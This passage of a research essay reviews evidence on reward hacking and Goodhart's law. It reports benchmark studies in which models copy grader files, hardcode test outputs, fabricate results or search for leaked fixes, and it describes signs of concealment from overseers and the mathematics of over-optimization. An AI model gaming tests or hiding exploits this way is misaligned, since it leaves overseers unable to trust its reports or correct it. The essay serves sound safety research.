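Current models give some support to both sides. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues that developers have put more and more optimization pressure on their models, and that the resulting systems are nice and somewhat naive, like "the world's smartest 12-year-old". *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, says that current AIs routinely write the expected answers to a test into their programs, train on the test data or play down problems in order to score well. Redwood groups the motives behind such behavior under "fitness-seeking", meaning a concern with performing well in training and evaluation, and considers the pattern still somewhat incoherent but increasingly recognizable.

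Both descriptions can be true, since a pleasant pupil can also copy answers. The copying matters more here because it is what the first boy would do. But it doesn't show that the models care about reward itself. A comment under *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* suggests that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, wants to "solve the task" in some kinds of coding work and probably wouldn't take over its own reward signal if it could. The commenter doesn't find this very reassuring, because the model seems to understand "the task" as something closer to what earns reward than to what people intended, which can include tampering with the tests. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise warns against looking only for AIs that care about reward itself, because similar motives are at least about as plausible and carry different risks.

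It is harder to say how much the models' good behavior should reassure us. Carlsmith complains that pessimists count bad incidents as evidence that alignment is hard but don't count the lack of more incidents as evidence that it is easy. A commenter on his essay replies that a reward maximizer would also behave well as long as it couldn't escape its overseers' control. Both have a point, because good behavior is evidence of good values only to the extent that an AI with bad values would have behaved differently. It is therefore fairly strong evidence for a model too weak to plan a deception, but it becomes weaker evidence as models become more capable.

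### When the makers would prefer a weaker AI

One argument for viewing training as adversarial requires neither a hostile AI nor a score-seeker. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* starts from the assumptions that developers make about what a system will learn. They might assume, for example, that a model trained only to predict text won't learn to make long-term plans. A superintelligence learns better than they do, so if one of their assumptions is false, it is more likely than they are to discover this or to learn something that follows from it. In that case the developers would be safer with a weaker learner, which already puts them at odds with the system they are building.

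This fills in a step that MIRI's dialogue leaves vague when it traces the danger to forces that select for particular outcomes. Two examples show that this step requires little hostility. In the first, the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations for low numbers of adults. Cannibalism increased in some populations, while in others the insects developed more slowly or became less fertile. In the second, the host of a fantasy game plans epic battles, but the players notice that under the host's own rules, bread, garlic and a weak healing potion make an enormous bomb. They blow up the final villain, and the battles never take place. The players have nothing against the host and have only learned the rules better than the person who wrote them.

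The most worrying case for AI is when training itself produces the flaw. Suppose developers train a superhuman AI programmer by rewarding good code and penalizing every security hole they find. If it writes a hole they can't detect, they give the code full reward, which trains the AI to write holes that its overseers can't see.

A commenter objects that a nuclear reactor built on false assumptions can fail without understanding anything. An intelligent system, on the other hand, might realize that an assumption will break down and do nothing about it, or even warn people. The reply is that the assumptions in question are about the learning system itself. This answers only part of the objection, because learning about a gap and exploiting it are different events:

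P(harm) = P(assumption false) × P(AI learns of the gap | false) × P(AI exploits it | learns of it).

As an AI becomes more capable, the middle term approaches 1. If the first term is 50% and the last is 20%, raising the middle term from 10% to 100% raises the chance of harm from 1% to 10%. But the last term depends on the AI's goals, and an AI that shares its overseers' aims would report more holes as it became more capable. So the argument doesn't settle Pope's question for weaknesses in a barrier, but it is much stronger for assumptions about the AI's goals. In the superhuman programmer example, training rewards the AI for producing the holes, so there may be no separate step at which better values could stop it.

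### Signs of a search against the overseers

Watching a model succeed at its task doesn't reveal what it is searching for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of an AI that developers rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the AI learned to run to the right. To tell a motive like getting the coin from one like running right, researchers need a case where the two lead to different actions. The paper's method creates such a case by changing only the model's beliefs about what earns reward. If the model's behavior then changes, reward is at least part of what it is after.

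The checklist below applies the same idea to the arguments above. The first two rows can identify a model that seeks a high score but isn't working against anyone. Concealment, or giving up a good score now for more influence later, is a much stronger sign of an opponent. Good results are weaker evidence when the model can detect that it is being tested.

| What overseers can do | Sign of a search against them | Sign of no such search |
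|---|---|---|
| Change the model's beliefs about what earns reward, but not the request | It does what earns reward | It does what the user asked |
| Block its shortcut to a high score | It tries a near-copy of the shortcut | It does the work, or says that it can't |
| Leave a known hole in a test or barrier | It uses the hole and hides the fact | It ignores the hole or reports it |
| Make checks seem less likely | It behaves worse | It behaves the same |
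| Let it choose which situations it enters | It seeks out those in which its rules fail | It avoids them or asks for help |
| Offer it influence beyond the current task | It gives up some of its score to get it | It declines and finishes the task |
| Repeat the tests on a more capable model | It exploits more holes, or hides them better | It reports more holes and exploits fewer |

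## How often do current models exploit flawed tests?

Researchers can run one of these checks on many models by leaving a flaw in a test and seeing which models exploit it. Those models are reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing the intended work. If better optimizers find more flaws, as they should according to the argument from search, stronger models should reward hack more often. Some measurements fit that prediction, while others seem to show the opposite.

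### Similar skill, different exploit rates

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on practical computing jobs, such as cleaning data, tracing a fault through server logs or speeding up a program. The instructions asked for finished files and mentioned neither monitoring nor cheating. Every job had an honest solution, but models could also take shortcuts, such as copying answers from a file intended for the grader or making up the results of a step that the visible check didn't repeat.

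Thaman counted an exploit whenever the log of a model's commands and files matched one of six patterns, even if the final answer was correct. A manual check of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs found three false alarms and no missed exploits, though fixed rules could still miss new kinds of exploits.

The jobs came in standard and hard versions. The hard ones took about twice as much honest work, with a median of 23 commands instead of 12, but offered the same shortcuts. These are the results for six of the models:

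| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but only o3 took shortcuts on the standard ones. Training seems to explain exploit rates better than skill does. The models with the highest rates were trained mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The two DeepSeek models make the best comparison because they share a design and the same pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mostly from worked examples and R1-Zero from reinforcement learning, and R1-Zero's exploit rate was more than 20 times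 as high. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the exploit rate in all four pairs of models it compared, by 32% to 170%.

All 13 models also exploited more on the hard versions, although a rise as small as 0% to 1.2% could be chance on its own. Thaman also linked tasks into chains where each step needed the previous step's output. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, became somewhat more common up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the model can't see, so the jump may be due more to models being unable to check their own work than to the length of the chain.

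When Thaman blocked access to the grader's files and verified every step, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Models that could no longer exploit the tests mostly did the tasks properly, whereas the AI in Arbital's story of repeated bans would have looked for another exploit.

### Programs that pass only the visible tests

A result in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the pessimists. Coding agents, which are AI models that write and run code on their own, had to build 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a data-format reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features and revise their code until it passed. Hidden tests then combined the same features, as a real user would. *SpecBench* measured reward hacking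 as the gap between the two pass rates, so a program that passed all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones had a gap of 65 percentage points.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. Models that scored higher on a general-knowledge test tended to have smaller gaps, but no model's average gap was zero. The trend is loose, since agents running Claude Opus 4.6, a strong model, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points. Gaps also grew with program size. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, although size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

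One agent, asked to write a compiler, instead stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the agent's attempts selected the table because it had the highest visible score.

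Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature of a database separately, and the features failed when a test combined them. Zhao and colleagues include such failures in their measure of reward hacking but describe them as not deliberate. An unfinished program can produce the same gap as a deliberate exploit, so stronger models may have smaller gaps largely because they write better software.

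Another comparison in *SpecBench* is closer to the pessimists' claim because it varies the amount of search instead of the model. Giving an agent more rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. Adding visible tests did not reliably help either. Tests that combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but fuller testing widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

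### Tasks a model can't do

Suppose a model exploits a test only when it can't do the task honestly. If it can do a share *h* of its tasks and exploits a share *c* of the rest, its exploit rate is

(1 − *h*) × *c*.

A weak model that can do half of its tasks and exploits the tests on 10% of the rest cheats on 5% of them overall. A stronger model that can do 95% and exploits the tests on 60% of the rest cheats on 3% overall. The stronger model cheats less overall, but six times as often on tasks that neither can do. *SpecBench* can therefore be right about a fixed list of tasks without refuting the pessimists, whose prediction is about *c*, the rate of cheating on tasks a model can't do. The formula is too simple for Thaman's models, which also took shortcuts when they could have done the work honestly but it would have taken longer.

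*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures *c* directly by using tests that contradict the task description, so a model can pass only by cheating. GPT-5, the best performer on the original tasks, cheated 54% of the time on one set of the impossible tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, as the pessimists would expect. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so *c* can fall as models become more capable.

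In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) ran nine models three times each on 20 tasks that models sometimes solve and sometimes fail, taken from three large open-source projects, including Linux. Gui removed later versions of the code from each project's history and cut off internet access, so a search for the real fix could not succeed. Gui then counted the models' attempts to find the answer and ranked them by severity, from looking for later versions of the project, to digging through the version-control system's internal storage, to searching the rest of the computer. Gui did not count routine browsing of the project's history or remembering the fix from training.

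Nearly every model made such attempts, typically after getting stuck while working honestly, and mostly on the hardest tasks. The models differed a great deal. On a subset of ten tasks, MiniMax M3.1 Flash made attempts on nine, while Kimi K2.7 Code did nothing more suspicious than check the installed packages, which Gui considers normal for that job. Claude Opus 4.8 did nothing more suspicious than that same check across all 20 tasks. Some of the other counted actions, such as listing installed libraries, could also be innocent. Gui did not test OpenAI's GPT models.

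Gui thinks models picked up this habit in training environments that leaked the answers, and doesn't see it as a sign of intelligence. One model's reasoning fits this view, because the model recognized the setup as a benchmark and recalled that such benchmarks sometimes leave the fix in the project's files.

Claude Opus 4.8 has a less clean record on other tests. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's audit for the coding-software company Cursor, found that 63% of the model's successful fixes on another benchmark came from retrieving the known fix. The model's score dropped sharply after Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), 22 models attempted to cheat on an average of 33% of 23 offensive cybersecurity tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most tasks, 19, but only 8 of those passes were clean. The results may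 disagree partly because the tests differ in what they count as cheating, since many engineers would consider it normal to look up a published fix. Still, a model's good behavior in one setting is weak evidence about its behavior in another.

### Learning what the grader misses

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tracked how models come to exploit flawed tests during training, which evaluations of finished models can't show. They rewarded models for solving programming problems, based on an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses. A complete set, which didn't affect the reward, showed whether a solution really worked. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and less than 10% on the complete ones.

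In the main run, the pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near training step 100 and then fell to 12%, which is consistent with Goodhart's law.

During training, the researchers repeatedly showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether a limited grader would accept it and, if it was wrong, how it might pass anyway. Two other AI models scored the answers. The model reached the researchers' threshold for judging correctness at about step 27, for predicting the grader's verdict at about step 47 and for explaining how to exploit the grader at about step 103. It didn't start sustained hacking, defined as hacking in at least a quarter of its solutions, until about step 164.

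The answers also helped predict later hacking. Among versions of the model that were hacking less than 5% of the time, those that best understood the grader's gaps were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those that understood them least. Because the questions hint that a grader may have gaps, the answers show what the model can work out when asked, not necessarily what it considers unprompted.

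The model's reasoning about the hacks also changed. At step 40, it defended 82% of them as correct solutions. By step 200, it defended 14% and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. In Turner's example, the model at first resembled a boy with a mistaken idea of hard work, and later more closely resembled the boy who wants whatever his mother will rate highly.

When the researchers corrected the reward by switching to the complete tests, hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps. The model still understood the grader's gaps, judging by its answers about them, which hardly changed. When the researchers brought back the flawed reward 80 steps later, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. In another version of the experiment, they fixed two of the three weaknesses, and the model shifted to exploiting the third. Thaman's models had finished training and mostly did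 honest work after losing a shortcut, but this model was still being trained and was rewarded for finding the next one.

The researchers also repeated the training with models of different sizes. After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) hacked 8% of the time, one with 7 billion hacked 48% of the time, and one with 14 billion hacked 65% of the time. This supports the pessimists better than most comparisons between commercial models do, because the flawed reward and the amount of training were the same. However, the models are small, and developers would normally try to correct a reward that produced so much cheating.

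### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Repeated use of the same loophole is a consistent kind of failure, but models also fail in ways that serve no goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, asked which kind becomes more common as models improve. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and divided its error into two parts:

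error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. "Error incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. A model with a bias of 3 and a variance of 1 has an error of 3² + 1 = 10 and an incoherence of 10%. A model with a bias of 1 and a variance of 4 has a smaller error, 1² + 4 = 5, but an incoherence of 80%.

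Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that was inconsistent. Even among answers to the same question, longer reasoning went with less consistent errors but similar accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the latter result was noisy. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, misaligned AIs would find it harder to carry out long plans against their overseers.

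*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the share of error that is inconsistent doesn't measure how large the errors are. A nearly perfect model would count as highly incoherent if its few errors were random, and a broken model would count as coherent if it always gave the same answer. A member of the "Hot Mess" research team agreed that the word "incoherent" had confused readers, and the team revised its account to make clear that the measure covers only the makeup of the errors.

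The study also has little bearing on flawed tests, because its tasks had sound answer keys. Hägele and colleagues expect consistent error to dominate when the training objective is badly specified, since greater ability reduces the other sources of error but not the mistake in the objective. They therefore conclude that reward hacking deserves relatively more attention.

The models Hägele and colleagues studied date from summer 2025, and later work complicates their finding about reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question agreed. Reasoning made agreement more likely in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, agreement rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026)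 also found that a model's wrong answers across repeated attempts often match, especially in reasoning-oriented models. These results undermine any general claim that more thinking makes errors more random, but they don't directly contradict Hägele and colleagues, who compared long reasoning with short reasoning rather than with no reasoning.

### Which trends to extrapolate

Models exploit tests more often on harder tasks, and this is the safest trend to extend to stronger models. It appears when the model stays the same and only the task changes, so differences in training can't explain it. It also makes *SpecBench*'s results less reassuring. People give stronger models harder work, so *h* may rise toward 1 on an old set of tasks but not on the tasks people actually give the models.

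Reinforcement learning on flawed tests will probably keep producing exploits for as long as developers rely on it, since the effect appears in several companies' models and in Beigi and colleagues' experiments. Better graders and further training could weaken the effect, so this forecast applies to the training method rather than to every capable AI.

No study supports a general relationship between capability and exploit rate. In Thaman's results, OpenAI's o3 solved more tasks than GPT-4o and exploited flawed tests far more often. Claude Opus 4.5 also solved more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its exploit rate was zero, compared with 3.9% for Sonnet. Extrapolating from these two comparisons would give opposite predictions about more capable models.

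These percentages also don't measure the chance that a superhuman AI would exploit a dangerous flaw. The shortcuts in these tests were mostly readily available, and taking them harmed nobody. Where Thaman could read a model's reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut would save time. A model that copies an answer file to save time might still refuse to disable a monitor. Incidents outside controlled tests are more direct evidence of whether models would do that.

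## How much does selection magnify a small error?

A system that always picks its highest-scoring option may end up with a shortcut even if it isn't searching for one. In Arbital's example, someone who uses unbiased estimates to choose among ten actions picks a bad one about nine times in ten. A more capable AI would compare far more options, and the effect of the extra comparisons can partly be calculated.

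### Rare outcomes become common

In *Optimization Amplifies*, the MIRI mathematician Scott Garrabrant draws numbers from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time. (Garrabrant's figure of 0.006% also counts draws below −4.) If someone makes *n* draws and keeps the highest, the chance that it exceeds 4 is

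1 − (1 − 0.0000317)ⁿ.

The chance is about 3% for the best of 1,000 draws and 96% for the best of 100,000. With a million draws, the chance of falling short is about 2 in 100 trillion.

Whether this helps depends on what the numbers measure. Engineers comparing a million bridge designs would be glad to find an exceptionally strong one, but if the numbers measure how far an inspector overrates each design, the same procedure picks the most overrated one. Garrabrant stresses that this doesn't require an adversary, because any optimization drastically changes small probabilities.

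Garrabrant's second example shows how a tiny change in the target can reverse the result. Someone draws numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. The top of the range is 0.501 away and the bottom is 0.499 away, so any draw above 0.998 beats everything at the bottom. If no draw lands above 0.998, the two ends are equally likely to win. With n draws, the chance that the winner comes from the upper end is therefore 1 − ½ × 0.998ⁿ, which is 51% for 10 draws, 93% for 1,000 and almost exactly 100% for 10,000. If the target moves to 0.501, these chances become 49%, 7% and almost zero.

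The reversal makes very little difference by the measure the search was using. Someone who wanted to be far from 0.501 and got 1 instead of 0 is only 0.002 closer to it. The example is a warning for people who also care which end they get but left that out of the target.

As noted earlier, search can't raise the chance of failure above the chance that a flaw exists. A puzzle that Garrabrant opens with illustrates this limit. The number 82,000 is written with only 0s and 1s in bases 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a rough probability estimate suggests that no number above 1 has this property in every base from 2 to 6. Garrabrant would trust that estimate, but thinks AI safety needs more precision because optimization magnifies small errors. A reviewer objected that the puzzle supports the opposite conclusion, because if no such number exists, a superintelligence can't find one either, and some safety measures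 might be bets of the same kind.

### Errors that stay small

Suppose a score is within ε of the true value for every option. At worst, the score is ε too low for the best option and ε too high for the chosen one, so the choice is at most 2ε worse than the best available. This bound holds however many options the optimizer compares, so strong selection does little harm if the error is small for every option.

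Few real scores come with such a guarantee. People check a score on the options they have seen, and a score that is accurate for nearly all of those may still be badly wrong about a few others. How much selection magnifies the error then depends on how common large errors are, that is, on the tail of the error's distribution.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyze the simplest case:

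score = true value + error.

The error is assumed to be independent of the true value, so you can't infer how wrong an option's score is from how good the option is. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and financial returns are a standard example. The normal distribution is light-tailed, so extreme values quickly become very improbable. Only about 1% of draws more than 4 standard deviations above the mean are also more than 5 above it.

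If true value and error are both standard normal, a score of 10 most likely combines a true value of about 5 with an error of about 5. That combination is roughly 70 billion times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 10. Selecting for higher scores therefore increases both true value and error, so it still finds better options. With heavy tails, a high score is more likely to come from one extreme value than from two fairly large ones. If the error has the heavier tail, the extreme value is almost always the error.

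The table below gives the average true value of the options that score above a threshold. True value has a standard normal distribution throughout. In the last column, the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number *x* with probability 1/*x*³.

| Score above | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
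| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

A little selection helps in both cases. But with the heavy-tailed error, stricter selection soon erases that gain, because nearly every top score comes from a huge error.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this holds generally. As the threshold rises, the average true value falls back to that of a random option if the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier online post on the same model, recommends stopping optimization early if the error is heavy-tailed and going "full speed ahead" if it is light-tailed.

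"Catastrophic" has a narrower meaning in this work than in arguments about extinction. Kwa and colleagues chose it to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model completely loses one skill while learning another. When error and value are independent, selection cannot make the average result worse than a random choice. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* joked that this might encourage an AI company, since the worst case is ending up where you started. The reply was that a random choice may itself be terrible, and for a superintelligence might mean irreversibly putting the world into a random state.

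*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes precise the difference between acting at random and competently pursuing a random goal. A robot that moves at random will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen goal would rearrange the world to suit it, and is competent enough to do great harm. Under the conditions the paper assumes, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes causes a catastrophe, while limiting its capability by the right amount produces valuable results.

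### When error and value are linked

The independence assumption is the weakest part of the tail theorem. One commenter in the online discussion of the model thinks selection is much more likely to go badly wrong because the error depends on the true value than because the error is independent and heavy-tailed. A review under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives an example of an error that doesn't resemble random noise. Smiles on human-looking faces usually indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with far more lifelike dolls than people. Similarly, an expert can usually tell a good research proposal from a bad one, but perhaps not if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

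The two sides are describing different versions of Goodhart's law. Garrabrant calls it *regressional* when selecting for a high score also selects for noise, as in the table, and *extremal* when the score is correlated with the goal under ordinary conditions but not at the extremes, as with the dolls. In the *causal* version, changing the measure doesn't affect the goal, just as warming a thermometer doesn't warm the room. In the *adversarial* version, others exploit the measure for their own ends. Kwa and colleagues modeled the regressional version and agree that the extremal one is probably more important.

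They also found that seemingly harmless departures from independence can overturn the good result for light tails. Suppose true value is standard normal and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. If they are independent, the average true value rises by one point for every five points of score. Now suppose every option with a true value above 1 or below −1 is scored perfectly. The score is more accurate and still unbiased, but a score above 6 is now about a million times as likely to come from a mediocre option with a lucky error as from an excellent one. However high the threshold is raised, the average true value of the selected options stays around 1 or below.

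*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends an earlier result of El-Mhamdi and Hoang by dropping the assumption that value and error are independent. If the two are jointly normal and value varies more than error, selection still raises true value without limit.

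The result is much worse in their other example, where true value averages 1 and is never negative, and large errors occur mostly when true value is close to zero. If one error in 10,000 exceeds 100, the options scoring above 100 have an average true value of only about 0.0001. A lighter tail makes this average fall faster. If only one error in a million exceeds 100, the average drops to about a millionth. So although a heavy tail is a warning sign, a light tail gives little reassurance unless we know how error and value are related.

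### What happens with reward models

Reward models let researchers compare this theory with experiments. A reward model is a network that learns to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers use its score as a proxy for human approval. In *best-of-n* selection, a language model writes *n* answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that people liked the results significantly more even when *n* was only four.

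Researchers commonly measure the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how often the optimized system and the original give each answer. If a system picks at random from the top 1 in 1,000 answers, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.9. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 12.8 for the best of a million.

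In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used this measure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgments would have been impractical, so they let a "gold-standard" reward model stand in for people. They trained other reward models on its judgments, optimized a language model against those proxies and checked the results with the gold model. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed

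R(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* × *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and *a* and *b* depend on such things as the size of the proxy and the amount of data. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.05, the score rises from 0 to 3.75 at *d* = 5 and peaks at 5 at *d* = 10. It is back to 3.75 at *d* = 15 and zero at *d* = 20, where all that optimization has achieved nothing.

The round numbers make the curve easy to follow, but best-of-n could never reach such a large *d*. The best of a million answers only reaches *d* = 3.6, and *d* = 10 would require more than 10⁴³ answers. Reinforcement learning can go further because it changes the model instead of only filtering its answers. Its curve has a similar shape, with log *d* in place of the last *d*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits training methods that have no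 separate reward model.

This decline is hard to explain with the tail theorem, which implies that errors shouldn't cause a decline if they are light-tailed and independent of value. Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for text strings that would produce an extreme score from one of the models. A language model that used the best string 1% of the time would diverge from its original behavior about as much as if it always picked the best of 1.7 million answers, but its average score would rise by only about 0.02. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the decline is that error and value aren't independent, though they couldn't rule out heavy tails because there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

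Later work shows that true reward doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a proxy is always too high by the same amount, it still ranks every answer correctly, so selection does no harm. The same paper reviews work in which true reward rises steadily, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. An error that wouldn't mislead a complete search can still slow down training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that if a bad answer gets a middling score, training may stall near it instead of moving on to better answers.

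Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of human feedback to the picture. Let *M* be the number of comparisons in the training data, *K* the limit on KL divergence, σ the spread of true rewards and *p* the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. In their model, the gain over the original system is at most

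σ × √(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}).

The first term in the braces limits how far the system can search, and the second limits how much it can learn from the feedback. With 300,000 comparisons, σ = 1 and *p* = 1, the gain can't exceed about 5.2, however hard the system searches. Ten times as much feedback would raise the limit to only 5.6. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise developers to increase *K* with the logarithm of the amount of data. In their tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, this pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

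This result improves on the 2022 law because it identifies when further optimization stops being useful. It also assumes that rewards are normally distributed, and it treats any answer that the feedback doesn't cover as average. The second assumption is reasonable for chatbot answers, but someone worried about a superintelligence's plans would dispute it, because the plans they fear are the ones that no feedback covers.

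### How to cap the effect

Developers often try to prevent overoptimization by penalizing KL divergence from the original model. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail if the score has a heavy tail. For example, the error in the table exceeds 1,000 once in a billion answers. A model could learn to give such an answer 1% of the time and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by about 15, but its KL divergence would be only about 0.15, less than that from picking the better of two answers. The penalty depends on an average over all answers, so making a very rare answer far more likely can add little to it.

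Best-of-n selection is safer in this respect because it can choose an extreme answer only after drawing it. It can make any given answer at most *n* times as likely. In Garrabrant's example, 1,000 draws raised a 0.003% chance to 3%, close to that limit. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for many heavy-tailed distributions, the expected score under best-of-n grows only like a power of ln *n*. If the chance of a score above *x* is e^(−√*x*), the best of 1,000 draws scores about 48 and the best of a million about 190.

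A quantilizer turns this limit into a design rule. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed it as an alternative to an AI that always takes the highest-scoring action. It starts from a baseline, such as the actions a person might ordinarily take, ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the baseline. For any cost that is never negative, therefore,

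expected cost ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost of ordinary behavior.

If ordinary actions cause an average of $1 of damage, a quantilizer that picks from the top-scoring 1% of them causes at most $100 on average. This limit holds even if the score ranks all the most harmful actions at the top, and it doesn't require knowing which actions those are or what kind of tail the error has.

The cap applies to each decision, so the risk adds up. If one ordinary plan in a billion is disastrous, a quantilizer with *q* = 1/1,000 has at most a one-in-a-million chance of picking a disastrous plan each time it decides. Over a million decisions, the expected number of disasters could be as high as one. The baseline must also be safe, which is doubtful if it includes long plans that no person would carry out without stopping to check the results.

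The cap limits benefits in the same way. If only one plan in a trillion would cure a disease, the quantilizer has at most a one in a billion chance of choosing it. Developers who want results far beyond what people can achieve would have to make *q* extremely small or start from a more capable baseline, and either choice weakens the guarantee. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proved a limit on the gap between proxy and true reward for a related method. In a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, one of its authors says this method has the same drawback and will probably help only when the original system is already capable.

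Other methods adjust the amount of selection to the situation. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the shape of the score's upper tail for each question and uses it to choose bolder or more cautious selection. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses answers of known quality to check whether the highest-ranked ones are really better, and sets the number of draws accordingly. Both need evidence about the highest-scoring options, which is hardest to get when the AI proposes something that people can't evaluate.

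### People already optimize against each other

Companies, governments and criminals all search for weaknesses in one another's rules without destroying civilization. In an online exchange about Garrabrant's post, one participant accepted that the argument applies to a superintelligence, but observed that people keep each other in check fairly well without a deep understanding of how human minds work. The participant suggested that people might extend this arrangement step by step as AI systems become more powerful. Another participant replied that software needs the same kind of protection against human attackers as against superhuman ones, and that the main difference is how much damage a failure does. The first participant agreed, but doubted that the AI systems people deploy would look like a single agent optimizing for particular preferences.

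The *n*-fold limit helps explain why human competition is usually survivable. Suppose a company compares 300 tax-avoidance schemes, drawn from the kinds that companies ordinarily try. If one such scheme in a billion would wreck the economy, picking the most profitable of the 300 raises the chance of disaster to at most 3 in 10 million. Tax inspectors and rival firms, whose people are about as clever as the company's, are also looking for ways to stop the company.

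But a search can be very strong even if it examines few options. The attacker in Yudkowsky's password story needed only a few hundred guesses because the timing leak showed which ones were worth making. For a planner that understands its surroundings, the relevant *n* is the number of plans it would have to draw at random to do equally well, which can be enormous even if it considers only a few. Human history is therefore good evidence about AIs whose plans resemble those people already make, but weak evidence about an AI whose best plans no person would think of.

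## Do the theorems on fragile value yield a probability?

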